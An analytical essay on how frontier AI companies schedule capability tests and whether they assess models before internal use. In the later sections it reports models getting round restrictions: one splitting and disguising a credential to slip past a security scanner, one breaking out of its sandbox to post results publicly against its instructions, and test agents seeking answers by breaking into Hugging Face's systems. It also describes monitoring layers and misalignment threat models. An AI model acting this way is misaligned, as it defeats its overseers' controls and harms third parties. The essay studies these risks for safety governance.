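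Companies rarely publish anything so specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 25% for its explanation of how capability assessments account for improvements after training. The company equips the tested version with tools that an attacker might add, but the reviewers wanted more detail, especially for reasoning models, which can improve just by thinking for longer.

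Outsiders will usually depend on the developer to tell them what happened after their test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before releasing GPT-5, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. A similar list could make the developer's account more dependable by asking for the date of the tested checkpoint, the kinds of training that followed and the result of any rerun. The answers would still be the developer's own, but a specific false answer is easier to expose later than a statement that earlier results "remain valid".

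## Testing at intervals during training

A company that tests a model only when training ends may discover a dangerous ability weeks or months after the model acquired it. Tests during training give an earlier warning, but thorough ones take too long to run continuously. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a numerical rule for when to test next. Each rule assumed that training would add only a limited amount of capability after a test, as does an argument from a near-final checkpoint. All three companies have since stopped using those numbers.

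### Effective compute

Developers can measure progress by training computation, which they know exactly, but this misses gains from better methods, which can produce an equally good model with half the computation. Effective compute includes those gains. To calculate it, a developer would in principle train several models of different sizes with one fixed set of methods and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that relates computation to performance. The developer would then use the curve to estimate how much computation those methods would have needed to match a new model's performance. That amount is the new model's effective compute.

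If a developer uses three times as much computation as before and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. Google estimated in the May 2024 version of its framework that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits a common rule of thumb. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so if both grow at the same rate, each grows by √6, or about 2.45.

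*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that spent the same computation on every new model would still reach a sixfold increase in effective computation within a year. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. A rule that counted only operations would have missed much of Anthropic's progress. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that the disclosure surprised people who had assumed much larger figures.

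### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold steps

OpenAI chose the shortest step. Its December 2023 framework, which applied to o1, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

Anthropic had published its rule three months earlier, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without another large run. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this interval to six months to avoid rushed and therefore weaker elicitation. It kept a limit based on time because it had no better way to measure how much fine-tuning and similar techniques add to a model's capabilities.

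Google planned the longest interval between tests, writing that it was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

How long each step lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months needed for a *k*-fold increase is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

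| Step | Company | Months at tenfold growth a year | Months at thirtyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI, 2023 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Fourfold | Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Sixfold | Google, 2024 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

Testing after a set multiple of effective compute makes tests more frequent when compute grows faster, which a fixed number of months does not do. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic's time limit, which was three months in the earlier version of its policy and six in the later one, would therefore have forced a test before compute had risen fourfold under either version. At thirtyfold growth a year, compute rises 5.5-fold in six months, so under the later version the fourfold increase would have come first.

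If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year, the three-month limit would have allowed it to rise 2.3-fold between tests, whereas Anthropic's later rules, which extended that limit, allowed a fourfold rise.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

Google defined its safety buffer in the same units as its testing interval. It planned to design its early warning evaluations so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the danger level.

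Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Its alarm then has to go off by 100 units. A model tested at 99 units might not set it off, and the next test would come at 594 units, just below the danger level. This schedule works in theory, but it leaves almost no time for the test itself. If training continues while the testers work, the model will probably pass 600 units before they finish.

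Anthropic's first policy avoided this problem by combining a sixfold buffer with a fourfold interval. After an uneventful test at 99 units, the next would come at 396. Effective compute could then grow by another half before reaching 600, which would take about 2.2 months if it grew tenfold a year, or 1.5 months if it grew thirtyfold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

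OpenAI tested more often but did not state a buffer. A company that tests more often can use a smaller buffer, but it still needs one. If OpenAI had set its alarm at the danger level, a model could have passed a test at 599 units and not been tested again until 1,198, almost twice the danger level.

Testers also have to convert the buffer into a score. Suppose the danger level is a score of 80, and each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the alarm should be set at 54. A fourfold buffer would put it at 60, and a twofold buffer at 70. A lower alarm is safer, but it goes off more often for models that are still far from dangerous, and each false alarm takes up the company's time.

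In 2024, Google said that if a model set off the alarm before the right protections were ready, the company could pause deployment or development, or add further measures, such as more precise early warning evaluations. An alarm might therefore lead only to another test. This is reasonable when the alarm is deliberately early, but if training continues, the second test needs its own buffer.

### Abrupt gains and faster progress

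The calculation assumes that scores rise at a predictable rate. If the model in the example gains 20 points per doubling instead of 10, its score rises from 54 to 80 after only 1.3 doublings, which takes 4.7 months at tenfold growth a year. Google's next test would not be due for 9.3 months, unless the three-month rule for fine-tuning triggered one sooner.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The scores of Anthropic's best models on the company's general capability index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months of extra progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, puts the pace at more than four times the earlier rate. If that pace continued, a six-month interval between tests would cover about two years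 of progress at the old rate.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and wrote that it could not publish details because they were sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the same method could produce another jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was close to the old trend again, so the jump did not mark a lasting change in the pace of improvement across releases. A general index can also jump without a similar gain in a particular dangerous skill. But a buffer has to cover the largest gain the company can't rule out, and one jump of this size shows that the trend alone is a poor guide to how large that gain could be.

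Progress can also speed up for longer periods. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Google published its sixfold and three-month figures the following month, too early for anyone to have seen the change clearly.

The pre-training results that OpenAI published in November 2026 show a much sharper acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, which OpenAI reported as log-perplexity. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. In a three-month interval, it would fall by about 0.0055 at the old rate and about 0.039 at the new rate.

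The data comes from only 13 models and a fixed set of text drawn from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change in slope is an artefact of the measurement. Even so, a company that sets its testing interval in months needs to recheck it against the current pace of progress, because models can improve far more in that time than they did when the company chose the interval.

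### Reinforcement learning and half-trained models

Effective compute was designed around pre-training, where scaling laws work best. It became less useful as companies got more of their gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

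If OpenAI had timed its tests by pre-training loss, it would have run very few while reasoning models were emerging. Including the computation spent on reinforcement learning might not have helped. If reinforcement learning makes up 5% of the total, doubling it raises the total by only 5%, far short of a twofold step, even if the model becomes much better at hacking.

In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* raised a similar objection to laws that assume capabilities come from larger pre-training runs. Anthropic had partly adapted its own rule by then. Its October 2024 policy applied the fourfold step to performance on automated tests in risky fields, so better post-training could also trigger a full assessment. A company with such a rule has to run quick tests often to find out when the slower, full assessment is due. This is workable, but improvements that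 the quick tests miss won't trigger a full assessment under this rule.

Tests in the middle of pre-training have a different weakness. The checkpoint is still a base model, so it may fail a test only because it has not yet had post-training. Google's 2024 framework accounted for this in principle by including in a model's capabilities anything that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and tools would add.

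To measure capability in that sense, testers have to give each mid-training checkpoint a short round of post-training. The round has to be nearly the same each time, or testers can't tell whether a higher score comes from the checkpoint or from differences in the post-training. A short round may still draw out less capability than full post-training, so the early tests are most useful for detecting a departure from the usual trend.

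### What became of the numbers

A precise rule lets people see when a company has broken it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Under Google's wording, even a three-month delay would have been hard to call a breach, because the company had only stated an aim. Google also did not expect to have the framework working until early 2025, and published a second version on 4 February 2025.

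Version 3.0 of Google's framework, published in September 2025, no longer contains either figure and gives no reason for removing them. It ties testing to events instead of an interval. Google would assess a model before its first external deployment, and assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The checks for such changes "may be triggered" by the end of a pre-training or post-training run, among other events.

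In April 2026, Google narrowed the rule again, so that it applies only if the gain could undermine Google's case for accepting the risks. Google also committed more firmly to checking for changes at the end of a post-training run, but it no longer mentions the end of pre-training.

Both revisions kept the safety buffer, but it is now much harder for outsiders to judge. In 2024, a reader could compare the sixfold buffer with the sixfold interval and see that they left no time for testing. Google no longer states an interval, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

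In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with a promise to select an "appropriate checkpoint". It pointed out that new capabilities now take less additional training. This is a good reason to stop relying on a doubling of effective compute, but it is also a reason to test more often during training, and OpenAI did not set a new testing interval.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy no longer uses the fourfold step to schedule tests. Anthropic instead promises to publish a risk report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and how well its protections address them. The policy also no longer commits the company to halt training unilaterally whenever its protections fall behind. The old intervals were meant to give Anthropic time for such a halt before a model reached the danger level.

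Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests could show that a model was well below a threshold, but the science was not good enough to determine whether a more capable model had crossed it. The second was that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The first reason is convincing because expert judgement settled the question about novel biological weapons in Anthropic's own assessments. But it supports adding an analysis of the evidence more than it supports dropping the schedule for collecting it. A risk report can cover several models and their safeguards together, which a test of one checkpoint cannot do, but a report published in June could rely partly on tests from February. The new schedule is also set by calendar time, so it has the same weakness as the old time limits.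 At thirtyfold growth a year, six months of growth nearly uses up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, as a different way to mark progress. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities come mainly from a model's skill at predicting, or compressing, a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure to inform safety standards.

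overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate of decline since February 2026, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months. At the earlier rate it would have taken almost three years.

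A company could also schedule tests by perplexity, as with effective compute. It might run a full assessment whenever log-perplexity fell by 0.02, which would have meant testing about every 11 months at the old rate and every month and a half at the new one. Unlike effective compute, log-perplexity requires no estimate of how much the company's methods have improved, because better methods lower it directly.

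Pachocki himself proposes limits, under which developers would commit not to cross a certain level until they had met a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. He admits that he does not know what these models will be able to do, and that current tests may not cover it. Developers could therefore use perplexity to decide when to test for new dangers, but not which dangers to test for.

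Comparing perplexity between companies is harder than tracking it at one company over time. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

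Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies could manipulate perplexity. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might find it hard to judge a less obvious change to the training data or objective. A company has a stronger reason to manipulate perplexity if crossing a threshold would stop its work than if it would only require a few weeks of testing, so perplexity seems better suited to scheduling tests than to setting limits.

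### Gains that perplexity misses

The most serious problem with perplexity, which also weakened effective compute, is that it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning or the benefit of longer reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this leaves out. He used 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch's capabilities index to their base models' perplexity and their release dates, adjusting for differences in how the models divide text.

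Among models with the same perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result holds for closed models, a schedule based on perplexity alone would miss about half the improvement in general capability. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a limit on perplexity led companies to put more effort into post-training.

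Kaplan shared Anthropic's own pre-training results in response to Pachocki. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, summarises three drawbacks he sees in using loss as a limit. He objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and he warns that companies can shift the figure by changing the training setup or the evaluation format, and that a limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

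*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the time spent below a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues make the same point. Once the limit is lifted, a company could apply all of those methods in one training run. This would produce the kind of abrupt gain that a safety buffer handles badly, so the company would need to test unusually often during that run.

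Kaplan's alternative is to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That speedup matters for any testing schedule. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year because computation grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold. If AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow almost 16-fold a year and effective compute more than 60-fold. A sixfold increase in effective compute would then take 5.2 months instead of 9.3.

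Companies already have much of the evidence needed to detect such a change. Under its recent frameworks, Google can judge this risk partly from records of its own research. In 2024, Google defined the relevant danger level as a model that could accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. But in September 2025, it redefined the level as a model that "has been used" to do so. Under the later definition, a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, so Google would need to set its alert threshold well below that level to get any warning.

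Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company to monitor such figures. The figures could show that the usual interval between tests has become too long, but Anthropic has not set a value that would trigger a test.

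On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of thresholds, using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

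## Whether company frameworks require an assessment before internal use

A company can also time its tests according to how people are about to use a model. The developer's staff nearly always use a model before customers do, and some models never reach customers. A framework that requires an assessment before internal use has to define when that use begins, which is difficult because staff usually start using a new model gradually.

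Suppose a training run has produced a promising checkpoint. A researcher samples a hundred answers from it in a sealed test environment to see whether the training worked. A week later, twenty engineers try it as a coding assistant on part of the company's code. Within two months, 5,000 copies are running day and night as agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and writing most of the company's new software.

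A framework can't reasonably require an assessment before the researcher samples from the model, because nobody can assess a model without running it. The 5,000 agents are internal use by any definition. The engineers' pilot could be classed as internal use or not. Exempting it lets a new model read and change real code before anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities, but requiring an assessment first may delay the people best placed to notice faults.

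The danger also depends on what a model can access, so counting users or copies doesn't fully solve the problem. One agent with permission to change the company's monitoring software could do more damage than a thousand agents that summarise meetings.

### Dangers that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that tests just before release come too late for some threats. The simplest is theft, because a thief can copy a model's parameters whether or not the company has released it, and would then have the model without its filters. People inside the company could also misuse the model, or it could take harmful actions by itself.

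Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published that April, focuses on companies that use their models to do AI research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would have unusually good opportunities for sabotage at such a company. Customers give a model access to their own systems, but its developer may give it access to the code that monitors it and the data that will train its successor.

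Apollo also warned that automated research could speed up progress until oversight inside the company could no longer keep up. Outsiders might not notice this progress, because the company would not have released anything. A few people could also gain a great deal of power. A release at least lets customers, researchers and governments find out what a model can do.

Anthropic and OpenAI now acknowledge that internal use carries risks. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage" when the harm comes from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. OpenAI wrote in the same month that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*).

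The argument for requiring an assessment before internal use is much weaker when the danger is misuse by outsiders, who can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it. Frameworks therefore have good reason to set different triggers for different dangers, and both OpenAI's and Google's do.

### The case for letting staff try a model first

The usual reply is that a company can closely monitor its own staff's use of a model and stop it at any moment, and that it needs this internal use to find faults before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports this argument but also shows where the argument fails.

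The model was built to work by itself for very long periods, and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to it and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often tried to get around it. In one task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.

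OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

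OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If so, a rule requiring a complete assessment before any use would call for tests that nobody yet knows how to write. A short assessment before a limited pilot and a fuller one before wide use would fit this evidence better.

But the same model also leaked a result that OpenAI could not recall. During an internal evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system. Under the benchmark's public rules, entries were to be submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leaked training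 method was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled a method for a new cyberattack either.

Monitoring has improved since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes that read the model's internal activity. A second model reviews the first model's behaviour, an AI agent investigates suspicious cases, and people respond to what the system finds. OpenAI also audits its internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitoring.

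Monitoring can't fully replace an assessment before internal use, as Anthropic's argument about risk shows. Anthropic considers it likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe, affects all of a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed. In that case it relies mainly on evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Some of that evidence comes from alignment tests, so the argument is weaker for a model that staff use before those tests.

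### OpenAI's "significant agents" and "large-scale" use

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires an assessment before some internal use. It covers any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including "significant agents deployed only internally". Every covered model must go through automated tests before deployment, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. A significant internal agent should therefore be tested before staff begin to use it.

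OpenAI doesn't define "significant". It could refer to the agent's abilities, its permissions, the number of copies or the importance of its work. The engineers' pilot in the example might be significant because the agent can change real code, or insignificant because only twenty people use it. It's also unclear whether the "capability frontier" means OpenAI's own best model or the best in the world. If a competitor is ahead, an internal agent could be OpenAI's strongest by a wide margin without advancing the world frontier.

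The rule is narrower still because the framework applies only when a deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. After OpenAI has written such a report for one agent, it may decide that the next one needs no new assessment. This avoids repeated work when the two agents are similar, but someone has to check the similarity.

If OpenAI decides that an agent is not significant, outsiders will probably never know that it considered the question. In its framework, OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments" and does not specify whether an internal deployment can be major.

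The framework also sets conditions for internal use once a model crosses a threshold, and these differ by type of danger. At the High level for biology, OpenAI requires security against theft, but it requires protections against misuse only before external deployment. At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI might meet this condition by showing that the model reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the model cannot access anything it could use to do harm.

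OpenAI has good reason to link this condition to cybersecurity. A model that can hack well may be able to break out of its sandbox or disable its monitors, which would make it hard for OpenAI to track all other dangers. However, the framework describes this risk as arising when hacking skill is combined with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI could therefore argue that a model that hacks well but lacks this autonomy does not need the safeguards, although the requirement makes no such exception.

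"Large-scale" isn't defined either, and the example shows why a number would help. Suppose the twenty engineers give the model 1,000 tasks and see no serious incidents. At 95% confidence, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If each of the 5,000 agents later completes twenty tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 serious incidents in 100,000 tasks every day. The successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about the larger deployment, even if the tasks are of the same kind.

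Use can also grow gradually from twenty people to two thousand without anyone deciding to begin a large-scale deployment. A limit on the number of tasks, copies or staff would give the company a definite point to stop and check. OpenAI could set a lower limit for agents that can change security systems.

The most surprising gap concerns AI research. OpenAI considers a model High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving each of its researchers a highly capable research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This benefit comes entirely from internal use, but the only requirement specific to that level is security against theft. Another part of the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model is High in any category. That partly fills the gap if OpenAI applies it to internal use, but the self-improvement requirements don't mention such a report.

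Models at the Critical level must have safeguards during development, so the requirement applies regardless of the size of the deployment. Even a small internal pilot of Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, therefore needed safeguards. The vague wording about internal use matters most for models just below Critical, which may already be very good at breaking into computer systems.

### The internal stage in OpenAI's November post

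OpenAI was clearer on this point in its post on managing frontier risk, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, a model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

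Internal deployment begins when staff start to use the model outside the isolated research environment, for example in a version of ChatGPT for employees. The model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. By this definition, the pilot in the example counts as internal deployment because the engineers use the model on real code, but the researcher's hundred samples do not.

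Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily others can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to measure how the model tends to behave. Once staff have access, OpenAI monitors all the model's activity and looks especially for attempts to send data outside the company. By default, staff who use Codex also have to use a reviewer that flags risky actions and refers them back to the user.

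This is a substantial improvement on "large-scale", because a company can tell much more easily whether a model has left its isolated environment than whether a deployment is large. But the tests that 日本時事新聞 describes at this step concern behaviour, not dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may also test capabilities in the safety review, but it places the system card and outside testing at the external stage, so a model that never leaves the company could have neither.

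The line also leaves some very large uses on the research side. OpenAI's example of research is a group of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is twice as many agents as in the invented company, but their work still counts as research if they stay isolated. This makes sense for sabotage, because isolation makes it harder for agents to damage the company's systems, but less sense for the danger that AI speeds up AI research, since isolated agents can still produce a better training method for a person to carry out.

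The post describes OpenAI's practice, but OpenAI has not yet added these stages to its framework. An employee trying to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise about internal use would still have to argue about what "significant" and "large-scale" mean in the April 2025 text.

### Anthropic's review and the model it did not plan to release

Anthropic's Model 2 is the clearest example of a model that a rule based on release would miss. The August report, which gives it no other name, describes a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and work with agents, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

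Anthropic included Model 2 in its risk assessment, which analyses the danger of misalignment mainly for that model and Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. A separate section covers other models. In its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models. In August it raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

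A risk report covers models that staff may already have been using for months, so it can't serve as the check before internal use. Anthropic's August report also describes a review process that takes place before internal use. Its usefulness depends on whether it can delay or stop the deployment. In 2025, Apollo advised against using an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 even inside Anthropic, which shows that a test can reveal problems serious enough to justify stopping a deployment.

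Outside reviewers at METR published their assessment of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the Axios article. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. Such a review can help correct the company's reasoning, but it can't prevent harm from a model that staff have been using since summer.

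Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could examine a model before it is widely used within the company, if their access begins early enough. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this level of access, and had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced the arrangement.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced another measure, aimed at the speed of AI research. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). It is one of several voluntary steps he presents alongside legislative proposals, which include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

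Unlike "significant" or "large-scale", 14 days is specific enough for an embedded evaluator to check. It is long enough for some useful tests, but not for one as long as SecureBio's 18-day study of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two-week wait is probably too short to slow research much. If new frontier models arrived every ten weeks, it would take up a fifth of the time between them, but researchers could keep using the previous model, so the company would lose only the new model's extra help for those two weeks. The main benefit is therefore the time for testing, and its value depends on what Anthropic does during the wait and whether a bad result would extend it.

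The 14-day wait also covers only one kind of work, so a new model could write ordinary company software on its first day, even though such work can give it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic assesses whether the model is safe to use there in a separate review before internal deployment.

### Google's "high-risk" internal deployments

Google distinguishes more explicitly than OpenAI between misuse and misalignment. For misuse, Google requires protections such as safety training and monitoring only before external deployment. It considers ordinary staff controls, such as background checks and access limits, enough to deal with insider misuse. OpenAI is more cautious about insider misuse, since its November post describes also applying the public product's filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to employees' use.

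Google requires a review before some internal use of models that have reached one of its capability levels for misalignment or automated AI research. A governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before a "high-risk" internal deployment begins, and at the most serious levels it must also consider a safety case. The review requirement does not apply to further development.

Google's September 2025 framework used the phrase "large-scale internal deployments" for this rule. "High-risk" is better in one respect, because it can include a single agent with dangerous permissions. But a company needs at least a rough risk assessment to decide whether a deployment is high-risk, whereas it can count the copies of a model without one. If the rough assessment underestimates the risk, the company won't do the full review.

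Google's internal review applies only to a model that has reached one of the relevant levels, which someone must first discover. The only definite deadline for Google's full capability assessment is the first external deployment. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use heavily but the company doesn't plan to release, would never face that deadline. Google's other checks during development might well catch such a model, but the framework doesn't set a date by which they must.

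A model reaches the level that covers faster AI research only after that research has sped up, so the review for that level also comes late unless Google acts on its alert threshold.

Google's lowest level in this area may help, because once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the danger, including from high-risk internal use. Google doesn't state how often it does this. The level covers models that are aware enough of their situation and good enough at evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. Google can also require monitoring of these models' written reasoning.

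The companies' rules would treat a strong model that staff use heavily but customers never receive in quite different ways:

| Rule | What brings the model within the rule | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, scope | It is a "significant" agent that substantially advances the frontier | Automated tests and a report to the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High in cybersecurity | Internal deployment is "large-scale" | Safeguards against misalignment |
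| OpenAI, November 2026 | Staff use it outside the isolated environment | A safety review, with tests of alignment and ease of monitoring |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Internal deployment | An internal review |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | A 14-day wait |
| Google, April 2026 | It has reached a misalignment or AI research level, and the deployment is "high-risk" | Acceptance of the remaining risk by a governance body |

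Elsewhere in the industry, the start of internal use is not a standard point for testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares when companies promise to run evaluations, and lists "before deployment, during training, and after deployment" as examples. A company that promises tests before deployment may mean before staff use the model or before customers do. Unless it defines "deployment", it can have thousands of agents work on its own code for months and still claim that the model has not been deployed.

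## Testing and training before anyone uses the model

A rule that covers every internal deployment can still apply too late, because a model also acts while the company trains and tests it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

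### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, before anyone knew the source of the break-in, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It thought the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

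The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on the prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its products. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks as intended, and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

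OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, twelve days after the agents first reached the internet. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

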